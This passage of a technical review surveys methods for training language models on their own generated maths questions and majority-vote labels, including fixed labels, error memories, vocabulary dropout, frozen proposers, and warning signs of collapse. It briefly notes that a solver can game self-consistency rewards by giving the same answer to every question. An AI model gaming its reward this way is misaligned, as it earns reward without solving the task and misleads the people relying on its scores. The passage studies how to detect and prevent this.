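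Labels from a fixed earlier model address the cause more directly. They don't follow the solver, so it can no longer earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues found such labels far more stable than fresh votes and about as effective. The method needs no true answers, but the labels stay only as good as the original model's votes. In self-play, that model would also have to label each round's new questions. Its votes would probably get worse over time, because the base model answered R-Diverse's later questions less accurately than the early ones.

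Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, selected either by the base model's true success rate or, without using true answers, by how often its answers agreed. Both versions avoided collapse for three passes through the data and performed comparably to training on all the problems with true answers. Three passes were roughly 1,090 steps, about twice as many as training on the full set took to reach its peak. The researchers warn that longer training could still cause collapse. The reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from.

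The problems were chosen to be easy and did not get progressively harder, so the result doesn't show whether a loop could safely move on to harder ones. Choosing easy problems also conflicts with R-Zero's filter, which discards the easiest questions.

### Learning from a record of past mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, which adds a memory of errors to a loop like R-Zero's. After each round, a separate model called the diagnostician compares a solution that doesn't match the label with one that does, and stores a description of the first difference in their reasoning as an error to practise. In one case, a solver found two candidate solutions to a logarithmic equation but didn't check which were valid. The proposer then wrote questions where skipping this check gives a wrong answer.

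An error leaves the practice list when the solver's average agreement on questions about it reaches 70%. The remaining errors also determine how many questions the proposer can write freely:

share of free questions = 1 ÷ (1 + *z*/*k*)

Here *z* is the number of failures linked to errors still on the list, divided by the number in the first round, and *k* is a constant. Half of the questions are free when *z* equals *k*, and three quarters are free when *z* falls to a third of *k*.

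Besides a moderate level of agreement, DiagEvo's second confidence filter requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. The ambiguous triangle question fails this filter because its votes are evenly split. The digit question still passes if the wrong answer, 55, gets six votes and the correct answer, 45, gets two. The diagnostician would then treat the correct solution as the failure and might record that the solver forgets numbers starting with zero.

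With the memory, Qwen3-8B-Base's average mathematics score rose from 63.4 before training to 72.3 in the fifth round, then fell to 72.0 and 71.4. Without it, the score peaked at 69.5 in the third round. The memory therefore raised the peak and delayed the decline by two rounds.

To measure label accuracy, Wei and colleagues had solvers vote on 200 shared questions per round and compared the results with reference answers that people had checked. With neither the memory nor the second filter, accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, it was 72% with the memory alone and 75% with both. The gain from adding the second filter is only six questions, so it could be due to chance.

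DiagEvo still relies on some outside information. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to tune its settings and choose the checkpoint for each run. The diagnostician is also an outside model, and unlike the base solver it has had instruction training. Replacing the default diagnostician, which has 4 billion parameters, with one of 235 billion raised the mathematics score by only 1 point. The benefit therefore depends little on the diagnostician's size, but the experiments don't show whether the solver could diagnose itself.

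### Forcing the proposer to vary its questions

*Vocabulary dropout* prevents a proposer from settling on a few templates by blocking some of its words. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) blocked a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, redrawn for each batch, but exempted those needed for formatting. A proposer that always starts with "A train leaves" has to find another opening whenever one of those tokens is blocked.

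After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics benchmarks with a 25% block and 39.4 without one. Based on the paper's error estimates, this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 38.3 without a block, 39.3 with a 15% block and 36.5 with a 25% block, and either change could be due to chance. The 25% block had made the questions more varied for both sizes, so variety alone doesn't guarantee a better solver.

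Dropout also left the labels unreliable. In this version of R-Zero, the label is the proposer's own stated answer. The share of correct labels fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last, with or without dropout. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the labels, Dineen and colleagues kept only the final-round problems whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 41.3 when trained on the dropout problems and 38.2 when trained on the ordinary ones. Dropout therefore seems to help the solver learn more from the questions without slowing the decline in label accuracy.

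Dineen and colleagues reported the final checkpoint instead of the best one, so they didn't use true answers to decide when to stop. A developer would still need true answers to choose the strength of the block, since the better setting differed between the two model sizes.

### Leaving the proposer untrained

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, train only the solver. In their method, DEO, a frozen model writes 2,000 questions per round and then tries to rewrite each one up to five times. A score measures how uncertain the solver is about a question. DEO accepts every rewrite that raises the score, and accepts others with probability:

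exp((new score − old score) ÷ β)

A rewrite that lowers the score by the constant β has a 37% chance of being accepted. A majority vote labels the resulting questions. The table shows averages on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds.

| Base model | Before training | Frozen proposer, no rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
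| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero, although R-Zero used more questions in the Qwen runs. On the largest model, DEO leads R-Zero by only 0.7 points, and about two thirds of that comes from one extra correct answer on the 2024 AIME. The results are stronger evidence that a frozen proposer saves time than that it trains a better solver.

Three rounds are too few to show whether DEO delays the decline. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that DEO's rewriting step could also introduce bad questions. Removing the words that make the triangle question clear would raise the solver's uncertainty, so DEO would always accept the change.

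Their theoretical guarantee is also limited. For an idealized version of the method, they prove that individual answers approach the accuracy of the original model's majority vote, even on difficult mixtures of questions. They don't prove that the solver will find answers the original model couldn't produce.

### Which warning signs need true answers?

The timing of the stop can matter more than any of these remedies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the last. Some of the possible warning signs need no true answers:

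| Signal | Needs true answers? | What happened in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the solver's answers | No | Rose in healthy training too, and jumped when accuracy collapsed |
| Distance from the original model | No | Jumped at the same time |
| Variety of wording | No | Gave no clear warning |
| Variety of solution methods | No | Fell mostly after the peak |
| Information gain between rounds | No | Fell close to zero before the peak |
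| Share of rewards that true answers would also have given | Yes | Fell towards zero during collapse |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Yes | Showed the peak directly |

Rising agreement is a warning only if accuracy stays flat or falls, and a developer needs some true answers to check that. A sudden jump in agreement is more informative, but in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues it came when accuracy was already collapsing. The jump is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, but it doesn't show which checkpoint was best.

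Rising agreement on the proposer's new questions can also be a sign that the questions have become too easy, as happened in the runs by Dineen and colleagues without dropout. For the smaller model, agreement rose from 50% to 86% between the first and second rounds, while measures of repeated wording barely changed.

Wang and colleagues also had the model attempt each of 500 problems eight times and measured the variety of its solution methods. Variety fell from 1.91 one round before the peak to 1.85 at the peak and 1.17 in the last round. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts fell from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6% in the last round, so the solver no longer found correct solutions to some problems it used to solve at least occasionally.

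*Information gain between rounds* gave the earliest warning. Wang and colleagues train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then compare how well it predicts that round and the next:

information gain = average prediction error on the new round − average prediction error on the previous round

If the average error per token is 1.2 on the old texts and 1.5 on the new ones, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero suggests the new round adds little. Across six training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised the average accuracy of these runs from 39.0 to 46.3, which is 0.8 points below the accuracy of the best checkpoint chosen using true answers.

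The calculation needs no true answers, though Wang and colleagues compared thresholds on benchmarks that have them. Their default scored best, but the four thresholds they tried differed by only about 1 point. A more serious limitation is that the gain measures novelty, not truth, so a proposer that found a new kind of invalid question every round could keep the gain high while the labels got worse.

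He and colleagues propose a test to run before the main training. They train a model on its own majority votes and record the *Model Collapse Step*, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would have given. Seven models reached it after 14 to 195 steps. Models that collapse later tend to gain more from training on true answers, and measuring those gains directly would have taken 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. By its own definition, the test compares the rewards with true ones, although He and colleagues describe it as label-free. It is more useful for choosing a base model than for deciding when to stop a run, because almost every reward is already wrong by the collapse step.

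A small held-out set can reveal a large decline but not a slight one. If accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way with 174 problems and 4 points with 600. That is enough to detect the fall from 43.0% to 28.9%, but not the first 0.3-point drop in DiagEvo. Using the set to choose a checkpoint also brings very little outside information into the loop. Choosing one of 15 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, which can be enough to preserve a good model but not to teach it a fact such as when a bridge opened.

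Wang and colleagues also used the information gain in training. Their system, ATRI, gives more weight to new material and stops when the gain stays low. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score was 50.2 with neither feature, 51.3 with the weighting, 52.5 with the stopping rule and 53.6 with both. When they continued training on selected outside data after the loop had stopped, the average rose to 55.7.
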